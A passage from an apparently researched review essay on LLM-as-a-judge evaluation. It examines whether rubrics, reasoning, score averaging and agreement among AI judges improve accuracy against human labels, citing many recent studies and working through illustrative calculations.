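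The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead judges. In many, the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, is better formatted or sounds more confident. A judge that relies on such cues will do worse than chance, as DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini did without a rubric. This selection lowers the scores in the first column and probably those in the second, so it exaggerates the benefit of human criteria.

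Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025) found a smaller benefit from rubrics on RewardBench, where a small judge already does fairly well without one. Their largest model, Qwen 3 4B, averaged 79.1% across four categories without a rubric and 84.0% with one. But each rubric covered a whole group of questions, and criteria written for a single instruction may well help more.

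The criteria that judges wrote for themselves in RubricBench were often irrelevant. Depending on the method, they covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the judges' criteria matched nothing on the human list. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to Mongo "to handle all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human criteria required an answer to say so and to state which cases it covered. The AI-written criteria treated the request as feasible and included checks for particular software libraries. The judge therefore preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that stated its limits.

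More computation didn't fix this. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 of its own rubrics instead of four. Adding human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash was far more accurate with two human criteria (75.4%) than with a full list of its own, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

A stronger judge doesn't seem to write much better criteria either. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4, which scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself.

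Sun and colleagues found a way to get good criteria without asking people to write them. They started with about 36,600 pairs of answers that people had already compared, and had a language model propose criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. Their method learns how much weight to give each criterion and which questions it suits, and looks for new criteria where the existing ones fail. For a new question, it selects six criteria before the judge sees any answers. With these, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using its own criteria and 83.1% using human-written ones.

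The learned criteria still depend on human judgment because they come from human preferences. Some of their success may also come from training and test data that share a source, since RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which Sun and colleagues trained on. They removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but their method could still have learned the preferences of the people who labeled HelpSteer3.

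Criteria matter most on questions about safety, where the better answer is often a refusal. The judges in RubricBench got 89% to 95% of these questions right with human criteria, but Gemini-3-Flash got only 25% to 29% with its own, far worse than guessing. The exact figure is unreliable, because there were only about 80 safety pairs and the same model scored 50% with its own criteria when Sun and colleagues tested it. Still, both teams found human criteria better by more than 40 points. Even the learned criteria, which matched the human ones almost everywhere else, scored 9 points lower on safety.

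Jayarao and colleagues saw the same pattern. A rubric that described what a proper refusal looks like raised Qwen 3 4B from 84.2% to 95.3% on safety, while letting the model reason at length raised it only to 87.7%. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse with the rubric. A judge can't work out by reasoning which requests a developer wants its model to refuse, so someone has to specify them.

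### When a rubric doesn't help

Checklists look less useful in a study that compared them with repeated verdicts made without one. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight AI judges evaluate every case ten times without a checklist, giving reasons each time. They combined each judge's ten verdicts, then used a checklist only for cases where those verdicts disagreed by more than a set amount. The checklist evaluations also ran ten times, so any gain from the checklist was in addition to the gain from averaging.

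The team tried six ways of generating the checklists, which gave 48 combinations of judge and method. Selective use of checklists helped significantly in 20 of the 48 when judges picked the better of two answers, but in none when they scored a single answer from 1 to 5. No way of generating the checklists was best for every judge.

GPT-4o wrote all of these checklists, and RubricBench suggests that AI-written criteria are weaker than human-written ones. The scoring test also had noisy labels. The human experts' scores correlated with one another at only .35 on the easier questions and .52 on the harder ones, so a small improvement would have been hard to see. The study is therefore evidence against routinely adding AI-written checklists to every evaluation, but it provides little evidence about good human-written criteria.

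A good rubric for one judge may also be a worse one for another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, took rubrics that people had used to grade student essays and added background information and three sample essays. They gave the original and edited versions to two AI judges and compared the scores with those of human graders. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is roughly the share of essay pairs that the judge and the person rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. These are the results for one of the three essay tasks:

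| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama 3.1 70B, original | Llama 3.1 70B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | .474 | .552 | .552 | .552 |
| Organization | .497 | .544 | .547 | .529 |
| Word choice | .452 | .554 | .547 | .507 |
| Sentence fluency | .459 | .553 | .559 | .523 |
| Conventions | .362 | .472 | .491 | .487 |

The edits brought GPT-4o closer to the human graders on all five criteria, but moved Llama significantly further away on three. Llama started out ahead, and the two judges were about equal with the edited rubric. The additions may have given GPT-4o something that Llama didn't need. On the other two essay tasks, the edits helped GPT-4o on all eight criteria and Llama on two of them.

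An engineer who improves a rubric for one model therefore has to test it again after switching to another. They also have to test it against human labels, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports edits that made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people.

The results on criteria favor the middle position, that adding a missing criterion helps more than telling a judge how to think. They fit the case for fixed rules equally well, since its supporters also want evaluators to look at the right facts. Skeptics expected criteria mainly to make verdicts more alike, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy gain of more than 20 points.

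But skeptics seem to be right about criteria that a judge writes for itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge contradicts itself when two answers swap places. These contradictions fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and reused it for every pair of answers. In RubricBench, most judges gained little accuracy from writing their own criteria, and GPT-5.4 gained none. The two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that a self-written rubric can make a judge more consistent without making it much more accurate.

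### Reasoning before the verdict

Most research on how AI judges reason tests whether they should reason before answering, but little of it tests whether they should follow prescribed steps.

Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised the average accuracy of three small Qwen 3 models by about 10 points each. They compared each model with its "thinking" mode on and off. With the mode on, the model writes out reasoning of any length before it picks the better of two answers. For the largest model, thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on questions that require reasoning and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on easy chat.

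The team also averaged repeated verdicts given without thinking. For the largest model, this added less than one point and tripled the cost, while thinking added 10.5 points and less than doubled the cost. Skeptics had expected averaging to do better than prescribed reasoning at the same cost. The comparison doesn't test that directly, because thinking isn't prescribed reasoning, but it does show that averaging is a poor substitute for thinking.

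Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word before it picks one, so when a judge is about to give a score from 1 to 9, researchers can see how likely each score is. Researchers usually take the most likely score. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives about the same result as asking the same judge many times and averaging the answers.

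In one test, four judges gave scores with and without first writing a brief explanation. When the average was used, they were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

Writing an explanation before scoring can make a judge less accurate, as a made-up example shows. A judge thinks answer A deserves 7 points, with some chance that it deserves an 8. It thinks answer B also deserves a 7, but suspects a serious error that would reduce it to a 4. If it has to write an explanation first, it will probably argue for the likelier score in each case. Having written that B is sound, it then gives B a 7 with near certainty.

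| | Answer A | Answer B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, no explanation | 7 (60%) or 8 (40%): 7.4 | 7 (60%) or 4 (40%): 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Average score, after an explanation | 7 (95%) or 8 (5%): 7.05 | 7 (95%) or 4 (5%): 6.85 | 0.2 |
| Most likely score, either way | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The judge's uncertainty about B was useful information, but the explanation removed most of that uncertainty. Anyone who looks only at the most likely score misses it and gets a tie.

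Wang and colleagues observed this narrowing in real judges. On the scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Averaging and explanations therefore work against each other, as the percentages of correct choices on RewardBench show:

| Judge and method | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
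| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o, average score | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average score | 72.7 | 79.3 |

Both judges did best with averaged scores and no explanation. When scores were averaged, adding an explanation lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points but made very little difference to GPT-4o's.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The judges of Jayarao and colleagues picked the better of two answers rather than scoring each separately, and on that task Wang and colleagues also found that small models needed to reason. One small model fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it gave no explanation. The kind of reasoning also differed, since Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, while Qwen's thinking mode produces long reasoning, which the model learned to do in training. A short explanation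 may commit a judge to an opinion without giving it room to check anything.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and found that reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation or a piece of code. It was mostly redundant for factual recall and short answers. In some cases it made the judgment worse by leading the judge to consider things that didn't matter.

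Stronger judges may depend less on explaining their verdicts. Feng and colleagues compared the consistency, not the accuracy, of 13 judges with and without explanations. Without explanations, most judges contradicted themselves more often when the answers differed clearly in quality. When the answers were close, weaker judges became much less consistent (one by 52%), while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent as before or improved slightly.

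All of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 human-labeled judgments of how well a text met a single criterion. The texts included chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and conversations. Raising the reasoning effort from the default to high changed each model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Of 27 comparisons between the two settings, only one showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on essays by people learning English. High effort cost 25% to 108% more than medium effort.

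This test varied the amount of reasoning but never removed it, and DeepSeek's default was already close to high. The study also included two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that write no reasoning and return only a probability for each permitted answer. Across 27 comparisons with the three reasoning judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. Both are specialized models, so their accuracy can't be attributed to the lack of reasoning, but the results do show that a judge can check a criterion about as well as the three reasoning judges without writing anything first.

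Checking one criterion at a time may leave a judge little to reason about, because whoever wrote the criteria has already done much of the thinking. Reasoning could help more when judges have to decide for themselves what makes an answer good. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reasoning judges trained better models than non-reasoning judges did, provided their reasoning effort was high enough. But the reasoning judges had also learned from a stronger judge's reasoning, and that same judge decided which trained models were better, so some of the benefit may just be agreement with it.

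### Prescribed steps

None of this shows that anyone should tell a judge *how* to reason. The thinking modes that helped did not prescribe reasoning steps. Systems that do prescribe steps usually prescribe criteria too. G-Eval, a 2023 system, gives the judge both and improved correlation with human ratings, according to *Agreement Without Alignment*. Because such systems combine steps with criteria, their results can't show whether the steps contributed anything.

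RubricBench again comes closest to testing a prescribed order of thought separately. Telling a judge to write criteria and then check the answers against them added only a few points for most judges. Zhang and colleagues also added steps in which the judge revised its criteria before using them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%.

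This fits the middle position's prediction that a judge with good criteria can do without a script. Meehl and Dawes also gave no reason to expect prescribed steps to help. The skeptics formed their view of such steps by studying intelligence analysts, and so far it holds up well for AI judges too, though the evidence is much thinner than it is for people.

### One criterion at a time

The middle position favors checking each criterion in a fresh session, rather than reading the whole rubric at once, to guard against early impressions. Huynh and colleagues found support for this in models from 2024. On the student essays, Llama agreed significantly better with human graders on 11 of 13 criteria when it checked each one separately, and never significantly worse. GPT-4o did better with separate sessions on six criteria and worse on four. The difference was much larger on another task, where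 the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text had followed instructions. GPT-4o's tau was .464 with separate sessions and .167 when it answered all the questions together, and Llama's results were nearly the same. When the judges saw all the questions at once, they tended to answer "yes" to everything.

Newer models seem to have less of this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges both ways, and accuracy differed significantly in only four of 27 comparisons. Reading the whole rubric at once did change 12% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge, but some of that was noise, since repeating the identical request changed 7% to 14% of verdicts in a sample of the cases.

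Separate sessions are therefore a sensible precaution with older or smaller judges. With newer judges, it is worth testing whether separate sessions make a difference. Early impressions don't seem to cause much error in the 2026 models, at least on the tasks in this study.

### Adding up the findings

Once a judge has checked the criteria, the exact weights barely matter, which is consistent with Dawes's finding that linear models can predict well without optimal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same and changed only how the verdicts were weighted and combined. A plain weighted sum was the most accurate method with one judge, while a more elaborate weighting scheme improved on it by 0.27 percentage points with another.

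In practice, most AI judges use equal weights, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). The paper objects that a verdict the judge is unsure about then counts as much as one it is confident about. Suppose a judge is 95% sure that one answer meets each of three criteria. For another answer, it is 95% sure about two of the criteria but only 55% sure about the third. Counting "yes" verdicts gives both answers 3 out of 3. Adding the probabilities gives 2.85 and 2.45, which preserves the judge's doubt, much as Wang and colleagues' averaging did.

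AI judges match human labels less well when they grade on a finer scale than yes or no. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI-written research reports, judges scored .72 to .76 against human labels when each criterion had two levels and .53 to .57 when it had three. Some of this gap is due to chance, because random guessing scores .50 with two equally common levels and .33 with three. It may still be better to ask for yes or no and use the judge's probabilities to gauge its doubt than to offer "partly met" as an option.

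A sum of separate findings might be more accurate than the judge's overall verdict, and RubricBench shows why. Even with human criteria, judges were wrong about 15% of the time or more, and some of these mistakes came after they had applied the criteria correctly. In one case, a programmer needed a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer did not provide one, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better. A fixed rule for adding up the findings would have held the judge to what it had found. Some of the British analysts who used ACH also departed from their own matrix.

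But adding up criteria can also cause mistakes. Another user wanted a screenplay that named a real professional quarterback. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real player, but presented him as a college player and wasn't a screenplay. The judge chose the first because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error because the judge treated an essential requirement as one item among several, as a plain sum does. To make one of five criteria essential in a sum, its weight would have to exceed the combined weight of the other four. The all-or-nothing groups proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are one way to deal with such requirements.

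Few studies directly compare combined separate scores with a single overall score, and their results conflict. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which averaging separate scores usually graded essays better than a single overall score. In their own test on following instructions, overall scores matched people's judgments better. GPT-4o's tau was .536 for overall scores and .464 for the share of "yes" answers from separate sessions, while Llama's figures were .470 and .445. But the test compared the AI judges' overall scores with people's overall scores, and the AI judges' shares of "yes" answers with people's shares, so the difference may come partly from the human labels.

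Adding up scores makes evaluators look more alike. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), another study of essay grading, graders' differences on individual criteria tended to even out in the total, for both people and AI judges. Some of this is the useful cancellation of noise that Dawes described. But the total can also hide disagreement, since two graders can give an essay the same total while disagreeing about what was wrong with it.

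Meehl and Dawes were right that precise weights aren't worth much effort, but their main claim, that the sum should beat the overall verdict, hasn't been settled for AI judges. Choosing between their view and Kahneman's would require comparing the sum, the overall verdict and the average of the two on the same cases, and none of these studies did that.

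## Whether agreement between AI judges shows that they are right

Many developers who use AI judges have no trusted labels to check the verdicts against, but they can still run several judges on the same cases. If agreement showed that the verdicts were right, and disagreement showed that the rubric was unclear, a developer could improve a rubric without human ratings by rewriting it until the judges agreed.

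### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this idea. Their five judges were three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. An editor model, also a version of Claude, first split each rubric into short clauses. The judges marked each clause as passed or failed on a sample of cases and gave reasons, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed about each clause. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of each rubric and never more than five clauses. It saw the cases the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human verdicts.

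Almost any editing might make judges more alike, for instance by adding examples that they all follow. Han and Kim therefore had the editor rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way, as a comparison. They tested the rubrics on 400 news summaries that experts had rated, 1,000 HealthBench cases in which physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion, and 360 replies from conversations. The results for the news summaries were:

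| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | .501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | .494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | .516 |

As skeptics of procedures would have expected, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 but did not detectably change agreement with the experts. Rewriting other clauses left alpha almost unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for the change in tau runs from −.037 to .021, so a small improvement is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

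On the other two datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. Alpha fell by 0.012 on HealthBench and rose by 0.027 on the conversations, a rise smaller than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had decided in advance to count as an effect. HealthBench was a weak test, because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the cases. On all three datasets, the judges matched people slightly less well after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the others, though each difference could be due to chance.

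Rewriting a rubric can raise agreement between judges without making them more accurate, as a made-up example shows. Five judges use a rubric to check whether a news summary covers "the important points". The experts mean the outcome of the story, and two judges read the clause that way, but the other three look for the facts in the opening paragraph. On a summary that includes those facts but leaves out the outcome, two judges give the experts' verdict, and four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree. If an editor rewrites the clause to specify either reading, all ten pairs will agree. All five judges will be right if the new wording specifies the outcome, and wrong if it specifies the opening facts. The editor has no information about which reading the experts meant. If it chooses theirs two times in five, as the judges did, then over many such clauses the judges will be right 40% of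 the time, as before.

The human-written criteria in RubricBench made judges much more accurate because the criteria contained information about what people wanted. Disagreement between judges shows only where such information is missing. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should say.

This method will also overlook any clause that all the judges misread, because the list includes only clauses they dispute. In a preliminary check, two judges from different companies gave the same wrong verdict on a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. The answer contained only questions, but both judges marked the criterion as met, one of them after correctly explaining why the answer failed.

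On the news summaries, agreement among the three small judges, which came from three different companies, rose from a kappa of 0.578 to 0.654. Agreement among the three versions of Claude rose no more than that, from 0.707 to 0.757. This is some evidence against the possibility that the new wording suited the Claude judges best because the editor was also a version of Claude.

### Judges that write their own rubrics

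Part of the agreement between judges comes from the rubric they share. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tried to measure how much by removing the shared rubric. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored texts that other AI models had written for 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In the main experiment, each judge had to recall what it knew about the subject, list its own likely biases, write a rubric with five headings, and only then score the text. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of judges.

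| What the judges shared | Texts by DeepSeek-R1 | Texts by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each wrote its own rubric | .22 | .25 |
| The names of five headings | .54 | .70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | .61 | .65 |

In the middle row, the judges shared only five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), and each wrote its own criteria under them. The average correlation rose from .24 to .62. The increase of .38 is 62% of the new total, so Song and colleagues conclude that shared headings alone restored 62% of the agreement. Sharing a full rubric added almost no further agreement.

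The exact percentage is uncertain. It would be 85% if calculated with squared correlations, the usual measure of shared variation. Elsewhere the paper reports correlations of .43 and .53 for what appears to be the same procedure as in the top row. Starting from those figures, the headings would account for only about 23%.

Judges with different rubrics can also judge well and still have low agreement. If one grades a horror story for atmosphere and another for plot, their scores may differ and both be right. Shared headings have them grade the same qualities, which is a good reason for their scores to become more alike.

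Song and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that judges with an ordinary shared rubric agree largely because they all reward surface qualities, such as neat formatting and a confident tone. Their main evidence is that when the judges had to recall relevant knowledge and write their own rubrics, agreement fell from .64 to .43 on DeepSeek-R1's texts and from .67 to .53 on Qwen's.

Their leading example is an investor pitch for an education company in China. With the ordinary rubric, Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, praising its formatting and its confident revenue projections. But the company planned to earn its revenue from after-school tutoring, and China had banned for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren in 2021. When the judges had to recall what they knew before scoring, Claude gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, and both criticized it for ignoring the ban.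 Gemini still gave it 9.9.

It is uncertain, though, whether the ban applied to the company at all. In the longer comments that the paper prints, Claude and GPT-5.1 both describe the company as offering vocational education. They fault the pitch for not explaining how the policy affects the company, rather than for proposing an illegal business. Both judges also found the financial figures inconsistent, which anyone could confirm by reading the pitch. With the ordinary rubric, the judges had given the pitch an average of 7.3 for financial credibility.

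Agreement would also have fallen if the new procedure had simply made each judge noisier. Suppose two judges' scores both reflect the real quality of a text, plus independent noise of the same size. The correlation between them is then

quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

A correlation of .64 means the noise variance is 0.56 times the quality variance, and a correlation of .43 means it is 1.33 times. A 2.4-fold increase in noise variance would therefore explain the whole drop on DeepSeek-R1's texts, even if the judges were agreeing about real quality. Extra noise is plausible because the criteria that judges wrote for themselves in RubricBench were often irrelevant.

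Song and colleagues argue that noise would have lowered agreement on every subject, whereas agreement rose for educational and academic writing, where professionals share standards, and fell slightly for literature. But each subject had only 12 to 19 tasks, and a correlation of .50 measured on 16 texts is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to .80.

On DeepSeek-R1's texts, agreement between the judges rose in English and fell in Chinese, while on Qwen's texts it did the opposite. Song and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' training data. But the judges, not the models that wrote the texts, had to recall the relevant knowledge, and the same three judges scored both sets. The reversal therefore looks more like noise than an effect of knowledge.

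The researchers had no human ratings and acknowledge that they can't say which set of verdicts was more accurate. Their experiment is good evidence that agreement depends heavily on what judges share, but it doesn't show whether the original agreement was mistaken.

### Comparing judges with people

Researchers need several people to rate the same cases to find out whether AI judges agree about quality or about something else. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two evaluators of each kind.

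| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | .356 | .357 | .207 | 58% |
| Made-up information | .349 | .364 | .239 | 66% |
| Meeting the task's requirements | .530 | .474 | .418 | 88% |

On language and made-up information, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as the people did, but much less with the people. This gap was much smaller for the task's requirements, the only one of the three criteria that Mukherjee and colleagues count as checkable.

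Noise in the human ratings can't explain these gaps by itself, because it also lowers the agreement between two people. Suppose each judge's scores combine something that all the judges have in common with independent noise, and each person's ratings combine something that all the people have in common with independent noise. The standard theory of measurement then gives

judge–person correlation = *c* × √(judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation)

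where *c* is the correlation between what the judges have in common and what the people have in common. For acceptable language, the square root is √(.356 × .357) = .356, so *c* is .207/.356 = .58. The same calculation gives .67 for made-up information and .83 for the task's requirements. If the judges and the people were measuring the same thing, *c* would be 1 in every row.

Averaging more judges removes noise, but it can't change *c*. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that, on language and made-up information, even the average of an unlimited number of such judges would match people's ratings slightly less well than one additional person would. On the task's requirements, the average of two judges matched people's ratings better than one additional person did.

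The contrast between checkable and subjective questions needs more evidence, since it depends on a single checkable rubric and on judges that include models as old as GPT-4. Calling made-up information subjective is also odd, because a statement is true or false whatever the raters think of it. The questions may differ instead in how easily a rater could check the answer on the spot. Results also varied by language. The judges' correlation with one another exceeded their correlation with people by .227 in Bengali but only .005 in Telugu.

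In a second dataset, AI judges chose the better of two pieces of medical advice. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445, but with people at only 0.128. The judges may have been wrong, or the human ratings may have been too noisy for any judge to match. Telling which would require knowing how far the people agreed among themselves, and nobody can calculate that because the dataset doesn't record who gave which rating.

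### Judges that hold steady when they shouldn't

A judge can also agree almost perfectly with itself and still be biased. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for repeatability and for a preference for one position when comparing two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, scoring .992 out of 1. Yet when it was given each pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored .988 for repeatability and favored one position about 63% of the time.

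These were the only two of the 16 judges that combined such high repeatability with such a strong bias. High repeatability was also easy to achieve because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so a repeatability score near 1 is very weak evidence of a judge's quality.

Insensitivity seems to be more common than position bias. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether claims went beyond their evidence. They require a valid judge to keep its verdict after a harmless edit, such as reordering a sentence, and to change it after a meaningful one. A meaningful edit might widen a claim about one river basin to cover all basins, or strengthen it by deleting the word "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further, and the researchers kept only the edits that most of them read as intended.

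On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Every judge detected the quantifier edits more often than the hedge removals.

This insensitivity is partly due to the test's design. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. A looser cutoff would have caught more of the meaningful edits but raised more false alarms. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, and their detection rates varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the meaningful edits, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout detected 9%.

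Judges that miss errors this often can all miss the same one even without a shared bias. If five judges each overlook a deleted "may" 79% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will overlook it in 0.79⁵ = 31% of cases, and anyone who trusted unanimous verdicts would accept those claims.

### Could the human labels be wrong?

Defenders of AI judges can reply that much of this evidence depends on treating human ratings as correct. But people disagree with one another, and the predictor that Chen and colleagues built from surface features alone matched many human votes. An AI judge that disagrees with those votes may therefore be right.

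*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people disagree in three datasets that software researchers use to test AI judges. In one of them, six people rated 400 short notes about code changes from 0 to 4 on how well each note explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the notes. On half of the notes, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

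Noisy ratings can make a judge look too good as well as too bad. On the disputed half of the notes, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six people's ratings had an alpha of 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another had an alpha of only 0.40. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to match. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

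With this fairer comparison, the best judges from the original studies scored below people in all nine overall tests, though in some cases only slightly. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were no better on the whole. They fell short even on code summaries that all three raters had scored identically. Their agreement with the raters on how adequately these summaries covered the code was between 0.52 and 0.68. Human agreement here is 1 only because the researchers selected the summaries for unanimity, and a new rater would surely have scored lower. Still, noisy labels are least likely to explain the models' shortfall in these cases.

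Noise in the expert ratings also can't easily explain the result for the news summaries. Han and Kim compared the judges with the same ratings before and after the rewriting, so noise would have hidden only part of an improvement.

A bias that people share is harder to rule out. The low values of *c* in Mukherjee and colleagues' data mean that the judges had something in common that the people didn't, but they don't mean that the people were closer to the truth. If people preferred short answers and judges preferred accurate ones, *c* would be low because the people were wrong.

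Some evidence suggests that a judge can be good at recognizing correct answers without being equally good at matching human votes, and vice versa. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.465, but close to last on JudgeBench, with 0.283. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.875, but only 0.489 on MT-Bench. Ties account for part of that difference. Excluding the comparisons that people called a tie, Opus matched 85% of the votes on MT-Bench, which would give a kappa of about 0.70.

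The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for preference votes. It is weaker when the label records a fact, or when several people have carefully checked the same thing. Even where the reply succeeds, it only removes one way of finding out whether the judges are wrong, and doesn't make their agreement better evidence that they are right.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement between two judges is evidence that they are right if each is usually right about that kind of case and their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose two judges each get 80% of yes-or-no verdicts right, with independent mistakes. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time.

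On cases that tend to mislead judges, a verdict is less likely to be right when two judges agree on it. Two of the judges in RubricBench were right about 40% of the time without a rubric. If two such judges made independent mistakes, both would be right 16% of the time and both would be wrong 36% of the time, so they would be right in 16/52 = 31% of the cases where they agreed.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two judges check a mathematical answer by solving the problem independently. Each is right 80% of the time, and its wrong results are spread evenly over ten possibilities. They will reach the same wrong result only 0.4% of the time, so a result they share is right more than 99% of the time.

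For the same reason, agreement on a specific fault means more than agreement on a score. In one case from Song and colleagues, three judges each wrote their own rubric for a financial report on a gaming company's overseas business. They gave the report 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 out of 10, and all three pointed out that it had invented overseas figures missing from its source. Three judges with different rubrics are unlikely to raise that objection by coincidence, and anyone can check it against the source.

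Judges also agree much more about averages than about single cases. Using their ordinary shared rubric, the same three judges ranked 32 AI models in almost the same order, with an average correlation of .99, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of only .72. Averaging over 100 texts removes most of the noise. The models also differed greatly in quality, and all three judges, as one would expect, ranked models without training in following instructions below the more fully trained ones. But averaging wouldn't remove a shared bias toward polished formatting, so the judges' agreement about two models of similar quality is much weaker evidence that they are right.

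A developer who has only the judges' verdicts can't tell which of these situations applies. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend a check that needs a modest number of cases, each rated by at least three people. The developer sets aside one person's ratings, then compares both those ratings and the judges' verdicts with the average of the other people's ratings. If the judges match that average about as well as the person does, their agreement with each other on similar cases deserves some trust.

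## Whether panels of AI judges make the same mistakes

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one AI judge can ask several and go with the majority. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

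### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Real panels fall between these extremes, and a formula from survey statistics shows roughly where. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Squaring the earlier formula for the noise in an average of correlated ratings gives the variance of the judges' average error:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

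A panel of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

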